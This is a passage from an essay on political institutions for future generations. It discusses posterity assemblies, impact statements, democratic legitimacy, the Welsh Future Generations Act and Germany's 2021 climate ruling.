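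John would add a financial incentive. His version of the assembly would consist of people under 40, and 30 years later a new assembly would decide how large a pension bonus they had earned. That assembly's own bonuses would depend on the next one, so each would have a reason to judge as its successor would, and this chain of incentives could extend centuries ahead. But each assembly would have to guess what the next one will reward, and they could all make the same mistake. The bonus also gives members no extra reason to prevent extinction, since nobody would be alive to suffer from losing it.

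A posterity impact statement would extend the environmental assessments that many countries already require for large projects. Legislators would have to publish the expected long-run effects of any law that matters beyond the next two to four years, giving future welfare equal weight however distant it is. A British bill that Lord Bird introduced in 2020 would have required public bodies to look at least 25 years ahead, but it did not become law. Cargill and John (2021), in *The Long View*, say the bill was created with help from a parliamentary group that had the equivalent of one full-time employee.

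In the mild version of this proposal, politicians who ignore a bad forecast would only be embarrassed. John and MacAskill also mention a stricter version, in which those politicians would pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. The premium could be enormous if future lives are not discounted. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, a law that raised the risk of extinction by one in a billion would reduce the expected number of future lives by 100,000. At $7 million a life, the premium would be $700 billion.

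Officials could not show that a new airport or university laboratory carried less risk than that, so they could stop almost anything. The strict version would bring back, through the accounts, the overshooting that Shulman and Thornley wanted to avoid. The mild version leaves voters and their representatives free to decide that some harm to the future is acceptable.

John and MacAskill's most ambitious idea is an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations. Its members would be picked by lot, their pensions would depend on later results, and a law would have to pass both houses. They present this as a speculative goal for the coming decades or centuries, because bodies with a veto tend not to survive. Israel's commissioner for future generations lasted from 2001 to 2006 and Hungary's from 2008 to 2012.

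They conclude that advisory bodies are safer for now. That may be right, but a body with little power can still be abolished. In 1995 the United States Congress closed its advisory Office of Technology Assessment, which had no power over legislation and had produced about 750 studies, most of them popular with congressional staff.

### Does a government have to answer to future people?

An upper house with a veto would frustrate present majorities, so it needs a justification that they could accept or that does not depend on them. Barrett and Schmidt think longtermism conflicts more starkly with legitimacy than with justice or equality. On the usual theories, a state has the right to rule only if its citizens consent, if it can justify its basic laws to all reasonable citizens, or if it follows a fair democratic procedure. Many longtermist policies would fail all of these tests today. A longtermist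 also cannot treat legitimacy as a good to be increased over time, accepting less now in exchange for more later, because an official who lacks the authority to take a farmer's field does not acquire it by making future governments more legitimate.

One reply is that some longtermist policies already have enough support. Barrett and Schmidt cite a survey by Tobia, Martinez and Winter in which most legal professionals and laypeople thought that the law could and should protect future people much more than it does. Measures against pandemics can also be justified by citizens' own safety. This reply is sound, but it covers only policies that citizens would accept anyway.

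Another reply is that emergencies expand what a legitimate government may do. Ross Mittiga has argued this about climate change, and many people accepted restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic that they would have rejected in 2019. But existential risk might last for centuries. Barrett and Schmidt observe that a permanent state of emergency should alarm longtermists themselves, because it invites the kind of lasting tyranny they hope to prevent.

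The most radical reply is that a state also rules future people and must therefore answer to them. If everyone subject to a decision should have a say in it, a democracy that ignores future people excludes nearly all of its constituents. The philosopher Ludvig Beckman argues that present governments do not rule future people, because future people can repeal any law they dislike. That is a good answer for a tax or a school curriculum, but future people cannot undo a warmer climate or an extinction by repealing a law. The case for giving them a say is therefore strongest where the damage is permanent.

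Future people cannot have a say themselves, even if they have representatives. Present people would choose those representatives and judge whether they had done well. Who will exist in the future also depends on the decision being made, so it is unclear whom a representative of "those affected" would be speaking for.

Democracy may also produce better decisions. Barrett and Schmidt discuss Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that under certain conditions a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter. If 1,001 people vote independently on a question with two answers, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. If each has a 45 per cent chance, the majority is almost always wrong. Longtermist questions are so difficult that each voter might be more likely to be wrong than right. But experts may not do much better, in which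 case a diverse public could still be the safer judge.

### Wales and Germany

Some countries already let future people's claims limit what a present majority may do. In the symbols used earlier, such a country would

maximise P(x), subject to F(x) ≥ n,

where n is the least it must leave to the future. Citizens' wishes are now the objective and the future supplies the constraint. But nobody can measure F, so real laws set targets that people can check or require officials to follow a procedure.

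The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies in Wales to set objectives that contribute to seven national goals, and to try to meet present needs without making it harder for future generations to meet theirs. A Future Generations Commissioner reviews their work and makes recommendations. Public bodies can reject a recommendation, but they have to publish their reasons.

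The Act's best-known test was a planned motorway around Newport, which the commissioner opposed. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road although a planning inspector had recommended it. He gave environmental reasons, but the road would also have cost well over £1 billion, so it is hard to know whether the Act changed his decision. The courts have given the Act little force. A High Court judge refused to let campaigners use it to challenge a school closure, because she read its duties as general aims that individuals could not enforce.

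Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went much further in March 2021, when it ruled part of the country's 2019 climate law unconstitutional. The law required emissions to fall to 55 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030, but left the path after that largely open. The government's environmental advisers had estimated that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards as its share of a global limit. The law would have left less than one billion tonnes for the years after 2030, under a year and a half of emissions at the 2019 rate. The court reasoned that such a small remainder would force drastic restrictions on people later. Schmidt (2023), in *The freedom of future people*, reports that the court based its decision on an "intertemporal protection of freedom".

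Within months of the ruling, parliament raised the 2030 target to a 65 per cent cut in emissions and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. It is less clear how much the ruling will affect emissions themselves, and in 2024 parliament loosened the yearly targets for individual sectors such as transport.

Everyone who brought the case was already alive, and many were young. The court protected their freedom in the 2030s and 2040s against a majority that wanted to postpone the burden. The German constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life with future generations in mind, but people not yet born had no rights of their own in the case. The ruling is therefore a clearer precedent for the rights of today's teenagers than for the rights of people in the year 3000.

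### Freedom now and freedom later

Schmidt extends the court's idea much further. He defines freedom as the options a person can actually take. People value options because their tastes change, they learn by trying things, and nobody is sure which way of life is best. This will presumably be true of people in the far future too, so a liberal who cares about freedom should care about theirs. A carbon tax that removes some options today may be justified because it preserves more options later.

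Adding up freedom, like adding up welfare, risks letting the far future outweigh everyone now alive. Schmidt calls this the swamping objection, and he mainly answers that the best way to secure freedom in the long run is usually to protect it now. Institutions tend to persist, so a free society is more likely than a dictatorship to leave free institutions behind. Free societies also notice their mistakes more easily. Governments that have promised freedom after a period of repression have a poor record of delivering it.

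He makes a similar argument about catastrophes. A pandemic takes away all the options of the people it kills, and even one that kills nobody may lead to lockdowns. He suggests that even a risk that never materialises makes people less free, because it lowers their chance of doing what they plan. But this last effect is small. Shulman and Thornley's programme would lower each American's risk of death by only about 1 in 1,800. If freedom rises in proportion to the chance of living to use it, the gain in freedom is just as small, and could not by itself justify much interference in anyone's life.

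Schmidt claims only that the two kinds of freedom usually coincide. Barrett and Schmidt discuss an example of Bostrom's in which they might not. Suppose a new technique allowed anyone with a chemistry degree to make a pathogen that could kill everyone. A government might be able to prevent this only by watching all its citizens all the time. Present people would be much safer but would lose most of their privacy, and the surveillance would give any future dictator a powerful tool. The argument from persistence then counts against the policy and the argument from catastrophe for it. A liberal would have to decide which danger was greater, with very little evidence about either.

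### Bodies that voters cannot remove

Critics object that voters cannot control judges and commissioners who act for future generations. A commissioner's job is to restrain the only people who can complain about her, so she might cite the interests of future people to justify policies that she favours for other reasons.

How serious this is depends on the body's powers. Welsh ministers can ignore the commissioner, and voters can replace the ministers. The German parliament could not ignore the judges, but they let it choose how to cut emissions and mainly told it to stop postponing the decision. An upper house with a permanent veto would leave voters much less control. A court that prevents irreversible damage also needs to know less about what future people want than one that chooses their energy system or religion.

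Legislators could protect such a body from hostile majorities by writing it into the constitution and making the text very hard to amend. But future people would then have to live under it too, even if they came to think it served them badly. Germany has avoided this so far, because two-thirds of both chambers can amend its constitutional clause on future generations, although no majority may abolish the guarantee of human dignity.
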